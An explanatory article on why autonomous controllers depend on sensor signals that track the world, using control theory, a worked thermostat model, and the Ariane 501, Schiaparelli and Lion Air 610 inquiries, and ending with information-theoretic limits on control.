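# Whether autonomous systems need reliable sensing to achieve their goals

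## What does it mean for a machine to sense its surroundings and pursue a goal?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for a time without a person steering it. Thermostats, lifts, autopilots and warehouse robots are all examples. Most of them have sensors, and the usual explanation is that the machine measures its surroundings, compares the measurement with what its designers want, and acts on the difference. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such machines, developed around that explanation.

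A machine can keep measuring, comparing and acting as its designers intended even when its measurements are no longer related to its surroundings. This can ruin the result or make no difference. A lawn sprinkler on a timer, for example, never measures the soil, but the grass still grows. Explaining when and why sensing matters requires some terms from control theory, information theory and the study of agents.

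### The control loop

In a home heated by a furnace with a thermostat, the sensor is a thermometer, which turns the room's temperature into a signal, the reading. A controller uses the reading, along with anything it has in memory, to command the furnace to turn on if the reading is below the setting and off if it is above. The furnace is the actuator, which turns the command into heat. How the heat affects the room depends on the environment, including the walls, the weather and any open windows. The sensor measures the result and the cycle starts again, which is why engineers call it a loop.

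Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, opens with this furnace. Textbooks on artificial intelligence divide the same machine slightly differently. In *Agents and Environments*, an agent consists of a controller and a body that holds the sensors and actuators. The system's policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to what the system has observed.

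The controller's only contact with the house is through sensor readings and commands. Goodwin (1993), in *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, asks the reader to imagine sitting inside the machine at a control panel, where lights show the sensor readings and buttons send the commands. If the lights showed a recording of last week's readings instead, the person could press the right buttons for those readings and the machine could still drive into a wall.

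### The right command and the right result

People easily confuse whether a heating controller computed the right command for the reading it got with whether the house ended up warm. An engineer can check the commands in a workshop by feeding the controller readings, but somebody has to go to the house to find out whether it is warm.

The Pearson textbook retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer's reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. They got out just before the explosion. The worker had followed the order, which was about the reading, but what mattered was the temperature of the batch. A similar problem occurred at home for one of the textbook's authors, who put new ovens against the wall behind the thermostat. The ovens warm the thermostat,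 so his study gets very cold when dinner is baking on a cold day.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives this gap a logical form. A requirement, R, is a condition on the environment. A specification, S, is a condition on the signals at the boundary between the machine and the environment. E is a set of assertions about how the environment behaves regardless of what the machine does, and it connects S to R. The designer has to show that E and S together entail R.

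Jackson's example is a lift. R includes bringing the car up to a floor and stopping it there. The machine relies on a switch in the shaft rather than measuring the car's position. The switch is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to a quarter of an inch above it. A rising car coasts another 8 inches after the motor cuts out, so if the machine cuts the motor when the switch comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The facts about the switch and the coasting belong to E. If the switch jams, E becomes false, and R can fail even though the machine still satisfies S. Checking the controller against S would not reveal this problem.

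Aircraft have the same structure. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of Lufthansa flight 2904, from 1993. The requirement was that the crew could use reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft was moving on the runway. The system relied instead on pulses from a wheel sensor, which assumes that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway and that the sensor detects pulses exactly when the wheels turn. The first assumption fails if a wheel skids over standing water, and the second fails if the sensor is dead.

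A mathematical proof that software is correct does not show that its model of the world is accurate. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, points out that such a proof shows only that a program agrees with its specification, and would rename it a proof of "relative consistency". On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith sees no reason to think a proof would have caught this error, since the designers' model of the world had left out the moon.

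It helps, then, to define the goal without mentioning the machine's insides. A system's objective is the set of states of the world that it is there to bring about or maintain, as judged from outside the system. For a thermostat this might be every state in which the room is between 20 and 22 °C. Goodwin uses a slightly richer object, a set of desired histories, so that a task can include deadlines or a clause like "never above 22 degrees for more than three minutes at a time". He also insists that success show in behaviour. "Go outside and see if it is raining" does not qualify as a task, because nobody watching can tell whether the agent found out. "Go outside and open your umbrella if it is raining" does. (Whether a machine with an objective in this sense thereby has a goal of its own depends on what one counts as an agent, and people disagree about that.)

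### Open and closed loops

A controller can also work without a thermometer. Boyd's *Feedback control systems* describes an electric heater that has to bring a plate to 150 °F. In open-loop control, the power is calculated in advance. If the air is at 70 °F and each watt warms the plate by one degree, the heater needs 80 watts. The plate reaches 150 °F if those assumptions hold, but if the air is at 65 °F, the plate ends up five degrees too cold and nothing corrects the error.

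The alternative is closed-loop control, or feedback. Boyd's closed-loop controller starts from the same 80 watts, measures the plate's temperature, and adds ten watts for every degree too cold or subtracts ten for every degree too hot. This divides the error by eleven, so with the air at 65 °F, the plate is now less than half a degree off.

Feedback suppresses disturbances from the air, but it also lets sensor errors affect the plate's temperature, which Boyd lists among its disadvantages. The open-loop heater avoids this problem because it has no sensor. If the closed-loop heater's thermometer reads 11 degrees too high, then by Boyd's equations the plate will be 10 degrees too cold, which is twice the open-loop heater's error on the cold day.

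The textbook definitions of open and closed loops turn on whether the controller uses a measurement of the thing it controls. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define them by statistics instead. They treat the sensor as a communication channel, possibly a noisy one, that runs from X, the state of the system before the controller acts, to C, the state of the controller. The amount that gets through is the mutual information:

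I(X;C) = Σ p(x,c) log₂ [ p(x,c) / ( p(x) p(c) ) ]

Here p(x,c) is the probability that the system is in state x and the controller is in state c, p(x) and p(c) are the probabilities of each alone, and the sum runs over all combinations of x and c. If the two variables are independent, p(x,c) equals p(x) times p(c), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. Otherwise the total is positive and equals the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If X is the toss of a fair coin, a camera that always shows the right face supplies one bit, and a camera that picks a face at random, independently of the toss, supplies none. Control is open-loop when I(X;C) is zero and closed-loop when it is not.

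The two definitions of closed-loop control classify most machines the same way, but they differ on a thermostat whose thermometer has failed. The loop is still closed on the wiring diagram, since the wire is there and the controller still acts on whatever comes down it. The loop is open by Touchette and Lloyd's definition, which is more useful for thinking about failed sensors because it depends on what information the signal carries rather than on the wire's intended purpose. Their definition of open-loop control includes any command that is statistically independent of the present state, whether the command is fixed, timed or random.

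### What a machine has to sense

Goodwin tried to give exact meanings to words that robot builders used loosely. He defined how much sensing is enough in terms of success. An agent is successful if it achieves its task from every starting state that the task allows. He used his other terms to identify what is responsible when an agent fails, by holding some parts of the agent fixed and letting everything else vary.

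An agent is capable if, with its existing actuators (Goodwin calls them effectors), some choice of sensors and controller would make it successful. A furnace too small for the winter is not capable, whatever thermometer it has. An agent is perceptive if some controller would make it successful with both its existing actuators and its existing sensors. A good furnace with its only thermometer in the wrong room may be capable without being perceptive. A good furnace with a good thermometer and a faulty control program is perceptive but still leaves the house cold.

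Whether a sensor is adequate therefore depends as much on the agent's body as on its task. An agent that has to open an umbrella when it rains must be able to detect rain, but for most other tasks it does not need to. Goodwin compares a large tank with a smaller vehicle crossing the same ground. The tank does not need to sense bushes and rocks because it can drive over them, but the smaller vehicle needs to detect the bushes because it can get tangled in them.

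The definition sets no minimum for sensing. An agent counts as perceptive if its sensors are good enough for its task, and some tasks require no sensing at all. Goodwin mentions the task of watering a lawn when it is already raining, which an agent can complete by doing nothing. An agent with dead sensors is perceptive for that task, since a controller that ignores them would succeed.

An agent that plans with an internal model of the world may also be interpretive. Part of its model pairs states of the world with the sensor readings they can produce, and the agent is interpretive if the model includes every pairing that can occur and no others. Being interpretive is separate from being perceptive. A robot whose camera has died can be interpretive if its model pairs every possible scene with a black image, although that model won't help it find the door. A robot with a working compass mounted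 backwards has all the information it needs to steer north, but it will head south unless its model accounts for the mounting. Goodwin calls an agent "sound" if its models are correct and it always prefers the plan it predicts will work. A sound agent can still fail if its body or sensors are inadequate for the task, or if it finds the plan too late.

Few real machines succeed from every starting state, so Goodwin adds a graded standard that scores each outcome and weights the scores by how likely each starting state is. Expected capability is the best average score that any agent with the same actuators could get. Expected perceptiveness is the best average score that any agent with the same actuators and sensors could get, so it can never exceed expected capability. The difference between them, which can be zero, is a fair measure of how much poor sensors lower the score on a given task.

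### How a reading goes wrong

"The sensor is broken" covers several different situations. Suppose the thermometer hangs in a room that is at 18 °C.

| Fault | What the thermometer shows | Information left about the present temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 17.6, then 18.5, then 17.9 | Some, and more if the controller averages several readings |
| Constant bias | 21, and always three degrees too high | All of it |
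| Inversion | A fall of one degree whenever the room warms by one | All of it |
| Freezing | 20, whatever happens | None |
| Replay of old data | Yesterday's temperatures, in order | As much as yesterday's weather reveals about today's |
| Complete independence | Numbers drawn by chance | None |

A sensor can be consistently wrong and still be informative. A camera that always shows the wrong face of a fair coin supplies one full bit per toss, since anyone who knows about the fault can swap heads and tails. A camera that is right nine times out of ten supplies only about 0.53 bits. Reliable sensing therefore means that readings vary with the relevant state of the world dependably enough for the task, and the readings do not have to be accurate.

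In Goodwin's terms, an agent with a biased or inverted sensor is still perceptive, because some controller could correct for the error, though the agent's actual controller may not. If a thermostat does not correct for an inverted thermometer, it turns on the furnace, the reading falls as the room warms, and the furnace stays on. A timer with no thermometer would have worked better. A reading that is frozen or completely independent of the surroundings is worse in principle, because no controller can recover information the signal does not contain, but in practice it may do less damage than an unnoticed inversion.

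The faults that matter most to whether autonomous systems need reliable sensing are those that leave a system's signals with no connection to its surroundings. Three terms are useful for discussing them. Grounded perception is an internal signal that depends causally on the present state of the thing the system uses it to act on, and changes when that thing changes. Philosophers have fuller theories of what grounding requires. Random output is drawn by chance, independently of the state of the world. Positional output is determined by a place in a layout, an order or a schedule, regardless of what is there now.

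Positional output, which depends only on a system's place in a schedule or sequence, is easy to mistake for perception because it can be orderly and even appropriate. A timer that runs the furnace at midnight will match the cold on most winter nights, but it sends the same command whether the room is at 12 degrees or 25. Similarly, *Agents and Environments* notes that an agent working through a fixed list of instructions may keep only its current position in the list in memory.

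A system built solely to sense has produced both kinds of output. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), somebody inadvertently fed simulated data into the live computers of the North American Air Defense Command on November 9, 1979, and the computers indicated a mass raid. Their input depended on how far the simulation had run, not on anything in the sky. On June 3 and 6, 1980, a faulty component in a communications computer produced false indications of an attack. Smith describes what appears to be the same fault as a chip that inserted random digits into the count of Soviet missiles. On each of the three dates, senior officers convened a conference to assess the threat.

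## How can a controller run exactly as designed and still fail?

Officers at the North American Air Defense Command looked into the false warnings before anyone acted on them. In most control systems, nobody checks the readings first, so the controller uses a false one to operate a heater, a rocket nozzle or an aircraft's tail. The consequences are easy to calculate for a heated room, and official inquiries have traced them for a rocket, a Mars lander and an airliner.

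### One room, six thermometers

Let T be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius. In each time step the room moves a tenth of the way towards the outside temperature, and the heater adds three degrees if it is on:

T(next) = T + 0.1 × (outside − T) + 3h

Here h is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The controller's only rule is to turn the heater on if the reading is below 20 and off otherwise. The objective is to keep the room between 18 and 22.

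If it is 10 degrees outside, the next temperature is 0.9T + 1 with the heater off and 0.9T + 4 with the heater on.

With a working thermometer, the room stays between 19 and 22. At exactly 20 the heater is off, so the room cools to 0.9 × 20 + 1 = 19. The heater then comes on, and the room warms to 0.9 × 19 + 4 = 21.1. It cools to 19.99, which turns the heater on again, and warms to 21.99. The room stays in this range because every cooling step starts at 20 or above, so it never ends below 19, and every heating step starts below 20, so it never reaches 22.

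With the same rule but a thermometer stuck at 15 degrees, the heater is always on. Starting from 20 degrees, the room passes 30 on the seventh step and keeps warming towards 40, where it would lose three degrees per step, as much as the heater adds. If the thermometer is stuck at 25, the heater never comes on, and the room cools towards the 10 degrees outside.

An inverted thermometer, which shows 40 − T when the temperature is T, can make a controller overheat a room or let it get too cold. In a room at 21 degrees, it shows 19, so the heater comes on. When the room reaches 22.9 degrees, the reading has fallen to 17.1, so the heater stays on and the room keeps warming toward 40. In a room at 19 degrees, the thermometer shows 21, so the heater stays off and the room cools toward 10.

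A thermometer that shows random numbers, a third of them below 20, does better than any of these. It switches the heater on at random in one step out of three. Over a long period the heat leaking out has to equal the heat coming in:

0.1 × (average T − outside) = 3 × (share of steps with the heater on)

The average temperature is therefore the outside temperature plus 30 times that share. If the share is one third and it is 10 degrees outside, the average is 20 degrees.

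The temperature varies too much around its average. In each step, the random heater adds a variance of 3² × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2. The room also keeps nine tenths of its previous deviation from the average, and so 0.81 of its previous variance. The variance V settles where V = 0.81V + 2, which gives about 10.5, or a standard deviation of about 3.2 degrees. The room is therefore outside the 18-to-22 range roughly half the time, even though its average is on target.

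Finally, suppose the thermometer repeatedly plays back an old recording of three readings, 19, 21 and 20. Only the 19 is below 20, so the heater runs every third step and the thermostat acts as a timer. The room settles into a cycle of 18.97, 21.07 and 19.96 degrees, which is slightly steadier than its temperature with the working thermometer. The heater comes on at the coldest point of each cycle, although nothing has measured the cold. The room is coldest then because the heater has been off the longest.

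The timer does so well because its schedule happens to suit the weather. To hold a room at 20 degrees, the heater must run in a third of the steps when it is 10 degrees outside, but in two thirds of them if the outside temperature drops to 0.

With a working thermometer, the heater runs more often, in about two thirds of steps, though its rule hasn't changed. At 20 degrees the room now cools to 18, and from just under 20 it warms to just under 21, so it stays within its range. With the timer, the heater still runs in every third step, and the room cycles between about 9 and 11 degrees. With the random heater, the room also averages 10 degrees.

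| What the thermometer shows | Room with 10° outside | Room with 0° outside |
|---|---|---|
| The true temperature | 19 to 22 | 18 to 21 |
| 19, 21, 20, repeated | 19 to 21 | 9 to 11 |
| Random numbers, a third of them below 20 | Average 20, standard deviation 3.2 | Average 10, standard deviation 3.2 |
| Always 15 | Tends to 40 | Tends to 30 |
| Always 25 | Tends to 10 | Tends to 0 |
| 40 − T | Tends to 40 from above 20, otherwise to 10 | Tends to 30 from above 20, otherwise to 0 |

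The controller followed its rule in all twelve cases. Even a test of the whole system would have missed the timer's problem in mild weather, because the timer works as well as sensing until conditions change.

### Ariane 501: diagnostic data read as flight data

Conditions changed for a piece of rocket software when the European Space Agency (ESA) replaced Ariane 4 with the more powerful Ariane 5. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the new rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board that ESA and the French space agency, CNES, set up under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions.

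An inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer, measured the rocket's orientation and motion. It sent the results to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. A second unit with identical hardware and software ran alongside as a spare.

About 37 seconds after the start of the sequence, the spare unit's software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too big, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The active unit failed in the same way about a twentieth of a second later. The data it then sent to the main computer included a diagnostic bit pattern.

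The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits to correct what Lions calls "an attitude deviation that had not occurred". This turned the rocket more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air, and the force of the air pulled the boosters off the main stage. The self-destruct system then fired, as designed.

The gyroscopes and accelerometers had not broken, and Lions describes both units as healthy when they switched off. The shutdown also followed the specification, which required a unit to report any software exception, store the details and stop its processor. Lions writes that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The board also reviewed the main computer and its flight program and found no further weakness related to the failure.

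The oversized number came from a routine that was used to align the unit before launch and had no purpose during flight. Its calculations depended on the rocket standing still in a known position, so once the rocket moved, the routine processed the movement as sensor error. In the terms of Jackson's lift, the routine relied on a fact about the environment that stopped being true at lift-off.

The alignment routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. If a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept the routine so that the software would stay the same.

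This did no harm on Ariane 4, because the number depended on horizontal velocity and could not reach the limit within those 40 seconds. On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. Like the timer in the heated room, the software had worked in the conditions its designers had in mind.

People had several chances to prevent the accident. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of conversion error. They protected only four, partly to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity, and reasoned that the other three either had physical limits or a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

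The tests had the same gap. Engineers could have fed the unit simulated accelerations from the planned flight while a turntable rotated it, and Lions concludes that this would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran the test, because the specification didn't require it. The project did simulate complete flights, but with software models in place of the real units. It had originally planned to include the real units, but dropped that plan in 1992. The board accepted that the reasons were technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that the unit's use on Ariane 4 had shown it to be reliable.

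Lions also criticises a more general habit of designing for random hardware failures. A spare helps when a component breaks, but not when both units share a design error, and here the spare failed first. The board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimate. The reference system could have kept reporting the rocket's orientation after the exception, because the failed calculation played no part in steering.

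### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

Acting on a best estimate can also end in disaster. ESA built Schiaparelli to demonstrate a landing on Mars, but on 19 October 2016 it hit the surface at about 150 metres per second. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, traces the error from a swinging parachute to the crash.

The lander carried gyroscopes, which measure how fast a vehicle is turning. The guidance software added up the turning over time to estimate which way the lander was pointing. This method can't correct itself, so if the software miscalculates one turn, every later estimate is off by the same amount.

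The Schiaparelli lander opened its parachute at about twice the speed of sound and began to swing back and forth. For a moment it turned faster than the gyroscopes could measure, and the inertial unit raised a flag to signal this. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily in one direction at the maximum measurable rate, though it was still swinging. By the time the flag cleared, the estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees and showed the lander almost upside down.

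The swinging soon died away, and Schiaparelli descended normally under its parachute. It dropped its front heat shield on time, 40 seconds after the parachute opened. A timer triggered the release, so it did not depend on the lander's orientation.

The radar then began correctly measuring the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. The software converted this distance to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of a small angle is close to 1, but the cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a true distance of 4 kilometres would have become an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.

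The software compared the radar measurements with the inertial estimates, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. Its designers had allowed for a faulty radar but not for a wrong orientation estimate. They had also reasoned that landing was impossible without the radar, so after five seconds the software used the radar measurements anyway and combined them with the wrong orientation estimate.

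Everything that followed made sense for a lander at or below ground level. The estimated altitude was under the limit for releasing the parachute, so the software released it. After the thrusters fired, the software estimated the lander's energy from its altitude and speed to check whether it could turn them off. The large negative altitude made the energy estimate very low, so the software turned the thrusters off as soon as its logic allowed. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, they ran for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and it fell for about 34 seconds. As it fell, it switched on the instruments meant for use on the surface.

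Tolker-Nielsen reports that "the software performed as expected". It even reproduced a sign error caused by an incomplete requirement, although the error did not affect the outcome. Tests after the crash also found nothing wrong with the inertial unit. The lander had actually been turning faster than the unit could measure.

Unlike the diagnostic pattern on Ariane 5, the lander's signals still contained a great deal of information about its situation. The gyroscopes worked again once the swinging eased, and the radar was getting echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been upside down. The inquiry board thought that a landing might still have been possible after the error, for example if the software had used the radar to work out the lander's orientation. But it had no such backup mode, nor even a check that the altitude was above zero. (How a system can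 notice bad readings is a large subject in itself.)

The error grew so large because the flag stayed set for too long. The project team expected it to last 15 milliseconds, and if it had, the landing would probably have succeeded. Nobody measured the flag's duration when the team accepted the unit from its supplier, and nobody tested the unit at its limit after delivery. The main contractor had written the mathematical model of the unit used in simulations, but the board thought the supplier was better placed to write it and should at least have been required to validate it.

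Poor modelling also played a part. The project's simulations left out the way a parachute's area pulses when it opens at supersonic speed, so they predicted much gentler motion. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the same event with a more detailed model, a significant number of runs exceeded the gyroscopes' limit. Schiaparelli's designers had tested their design against many random combinations of conditions. Tolker-Nielsen notes that such results are meaningless if one of the underlying models is wrong, and that nobody had added a worst-case analysis.

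The project was also short of money throughout, and gave up its duplicate electronics partway through to save costs. Launch opportunities for Mars come every 26 months, and pressure to meet the 2016 one led to what the report calls "undue shortcuts" in the software for handling failures. The board gave four root causes: the parachute modelling, the handling of the gyroscopes' limit, the lack of robustness in the design, and the management of subcontractors. It thought the other three would probably have stayed hidden if the flag had been shorter, because the lander would have landed safely and nobody would have investigated.

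### Lion Air 610: one false angle

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flying as Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes a simpler sensor error than the ones on Ariane 5 and Schiaparelli. A small vane on the left side of the nose read about 21 degrees too high throughout the flight.

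The vane measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like the older aircraft. This also meant pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training.

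MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack was above a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with a switch on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

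The aircraft had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one, depending on which of two flight computers was active. The computers alternated from flight to flight, starting with the left one whenever the aircraft was powered up. Flight 610 was the aircraft's first of the day, so MCAS used the left vane. At one point early in the flight, the left vane showed 18 degrees nose-up while the right one showed 3 degrees nose-down.

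As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew raised the flaps, the stabilizer pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. They extended the flaps again and later raised them a second time. MCAS then activated more than twenty times in six and a half minutes.

For most of that time the captain kept control by pulling back on the column and using the switch to undo each movement of the stabilizer. He then handed over to the first officer, who held the switch for shorter periods and only partly undid each movement. In less than a minute the stabilizer went from 5.4 to 0.3 on the scale pilots use, where 0 is fully nose-down. The first officer was eventually pulling on the column with more than 100 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75. Shortly before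 the recordings ended, the aircraft was descending at over 10,000 feet per minute.

MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do when the angle of attack was high, and its use of a single vane met the certification requirements. But a related warning, meant to show that the two vanes disagreed, did not work as intended because the software displayed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing had found the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

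Because the error was constant, a controller that knew about it could have subtracted 21 degrees and flown normally. The right vane was also available, so the aircraft had enough information to recognise that it was not about to stall. In Goodwin's terms, the aircraft was still perceptive, but MCAS did not use this information.

The previous evening's flight is the best evidence that the false reading alone did not make a crash inevitable. The same aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty vane, and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down then too. After about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, the crew used two switches to cut power to the stabilizer's motor, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer in response to the false reading. They then moved the stabilizer by hand and landed safely.

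The existing procedure for a "runaway" stabilizer included switching off the motor, and Boeing relied on pilots knowing it. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, react within about three seconds, and fully correct any unwanted movement. Jackson would call these assumptions about the environment, since the pilots are outside the machine. On flight 610 the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but he did not use the switch until MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for ten seconds. KNKT found this delay understandable. A runaway stabilizer normally moves continuously, but this one kept stopping and starting, and the crew were dealing with several other warnings. They also didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and the training, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed to this.

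Those assumptions led Boeing to classify an unwanted activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A more severe rating would have required Boeing to trace the effects of individual failures, such as a bad vane. KNKT considers that a more severe rating should also have ruled out reliance on a single sensor, since the probability of a hazardous failure must be below one in ten million, which generally takes two sensors to achieve.

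The assessment was also out of date. Boeing had originally let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised this to 2.5 degrees at low speeds after flight tests. Two uncorrected activations could now push the stabilizer to its nose-down limit. Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted activations covered only the 0.6-degree movement, and they did not reproduce a false angle-of-attack reading or the other warnings it sets off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but decided they were no worse than a single one, because the pilots would correct each one. Boeing didn't update one of its main safety documents after the change, and KNKT found that the FAA had not supervised the process closely enough.

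The false reading came from a series of maintenance failures. The aircraft's original left vane had been causing faults on the captain's display, so an engineer in Denpasar replaced it the day before the crash. An American repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had worked on the replacement in 2017 and had most likely miscalibrated it. The company had no written instructions for using its test equipment, and one switch in the wrong position could have introduced the error and hidden it. The engineer said the new vane had passed its installation test, but he had not recorded the results, and the photographs he provided were of a different aircraft. Investigators later ran the same test on a vane they had deliberately misaligned, and the vane failed.

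The crew of the previous flight then wrote a report that mentioned the disagreements in speed and altitude but left out the shaking column and the switches they had used to stop the stabilizer. As a result, neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew knew about the most serious symptoms or the solution. On flight 610, the first officer had trouble finding the right checklist, and when the captain handed over control, he did not explain how much he had been correcting the stabilizer. Lion Air's training records showed that both men had had similar difficulties before. Air traffic controllers added to the crew's workload by giving them eight heading changes after they reported a problem, though the crew never declared an emergency.

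KNKT lists nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them. They include Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, the missing warning, the bad repair and the way the crew worked together. In March 2019, before KNKT had finished its report, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another angle-of-attack sensor failed.

In its response to the report, Boeing said that MCAS would now turn on only if both vanes agreed, would activate only once on a false reading, and would never move the stabilizer further than the pilots could counteract with the control column. These changes limit the aircraft's response to a false reading but don't make the vanes more accurate.

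## How much can information from sensors add to control?

In mild weather, a controller with a working thermometer heated the room no better than one with a well-timed recording, but once it got colder outside, it kept the room about ten degrees warmer. How much a sensor adds therefore depends on how well the controller could have done without it.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) proves that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than the best open-loop control could. Their 2004 paper, which defines open and closed loops by mutual information, gives a second, more revealing proof.

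### Uncertainty before and after a command

They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a system is in state x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A ball equally likely to be in any of eight boxes has three bits, and a coin that is certainly heads has none. If X is the state before a command and X′ is the state after it, the controller has removed ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) bits of entropy.

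Some commands reduce entropy without a sensor. Tilting a tray sends every ball on it to the same side, wherever the balls started. Sliding the tray a metre to the left moves the balls but leaves their positions on it as uncertain as before, and shaking it makes their positions more uncertain.

Control counts as open-loop whenever the controller's state, C, is independent of the system's state, X. Any limit on open-loop control therefore also applies to a controller whose readings no longer depend on the system.

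One such limit concerns random commands. Suppose a controller draws its command by chance. An observer who knows which command it drew will on average be less uncertain about the result than one who doesn't, or at best equally uncertain, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), the average entropy that remains once C is known. That average can't be lower than the entropy left by the best single command:

H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C) ≥ min over c of H(X′|c)

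So a random choice of command never removes more entropy in one step than the best fixed command. (Over many steps, and for other kinds of goal, acting at random can have advantages.)

### A coin and a camera

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a logic gate that either keeps a bit or flips it. A coin in a box works the same way. The controller can leave the coin alone or turn it over, and the goal is for the coin to end up heads.

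If the coin starts out fair, no open-loop controller can reduce its entropy below one bit. The coin ends up heads half the time whether the controller always leaves it, always turns it over or decides by chance.

A random controller can do harm if the coin is not fair. A coin that starts out heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a fixed command, either to turn it over or to leave it alone, doesn't change that. Turning it over at random half the time raises the entropy to one bit, because the controller's random choice adds uncertainty.

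Suppose the controller now has a camera that always shows the correct face, and it turns the coin over whenever the camera shows tails. The coin ends up heads every time. The camera provides one bit of information about the fair coin, and the controller uses it to remove one bit of entropy. According to the theorem, no controller limited to these two commands could do this with less information.

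### Why one bit buys at most one bit

The theorem is the inequality

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes. One term on the right is the most entropy that any open-loop controller with the same commands could remove, and the other is the mutual information between the system and the controller.

For the proof, we look only at the occasions when the controller gives one particular command, c. On those occasions, the system's states follow the probabilities p(x|c), which may be much narrower than the original p(x). For example, the controller with the perfect camera turns the coin over only when it shows tails.

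Within this group of occasions the command never varies, so the controller is acting exactly like an open-loop controller on a system with probabilities p(x|c). It therefore can't remove more entropy than the best open-loop controller:

H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH(open, max)

Averaging over all the commands gives

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH(open, max)

An observer who doesn't know the command is at least as uncertain as one who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and the right side is a lower limit for H(X′) as well. Subtracting both from H(X) gives

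ΔH(closed) ≤ H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH(open, max)

H(X) − H(X|C) is the amount by which knowing the controller's state reduces uncertainty about the system, which is the mutual information I(X;C).

The open-loop maximum has to cover every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one, because a fixed command may work far better on the narrow p(x|c) than on p(x). *Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, illustrates this with a guessing game. A computer draws one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it drew. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

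A player who sees no digits can do no better than enter a fixed string other than 00000, which lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first four digits and guesses that the last is 1 lowers it to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17 bits. The open-loop maximum here is one bit, not 0.06, because a player without any information could remove a whole bit by always entering 11111 if the computer drew only 00000 and 11111, with equal probability. The theorem therefore implies that the player who removed 2.17 bits had at least 1.17 bits of information. That player actually had four bits, so the theorem's minimum can be well below the amount a controller used.

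Information can also add nothing to control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an earlier guide that introduced the game, describes a player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each. The entries carry all five bits of information about the computer's string, but the output keeps its full five bits of entropy. Because the entries never match the string, this player does slightly worse than one who guesses without looking.

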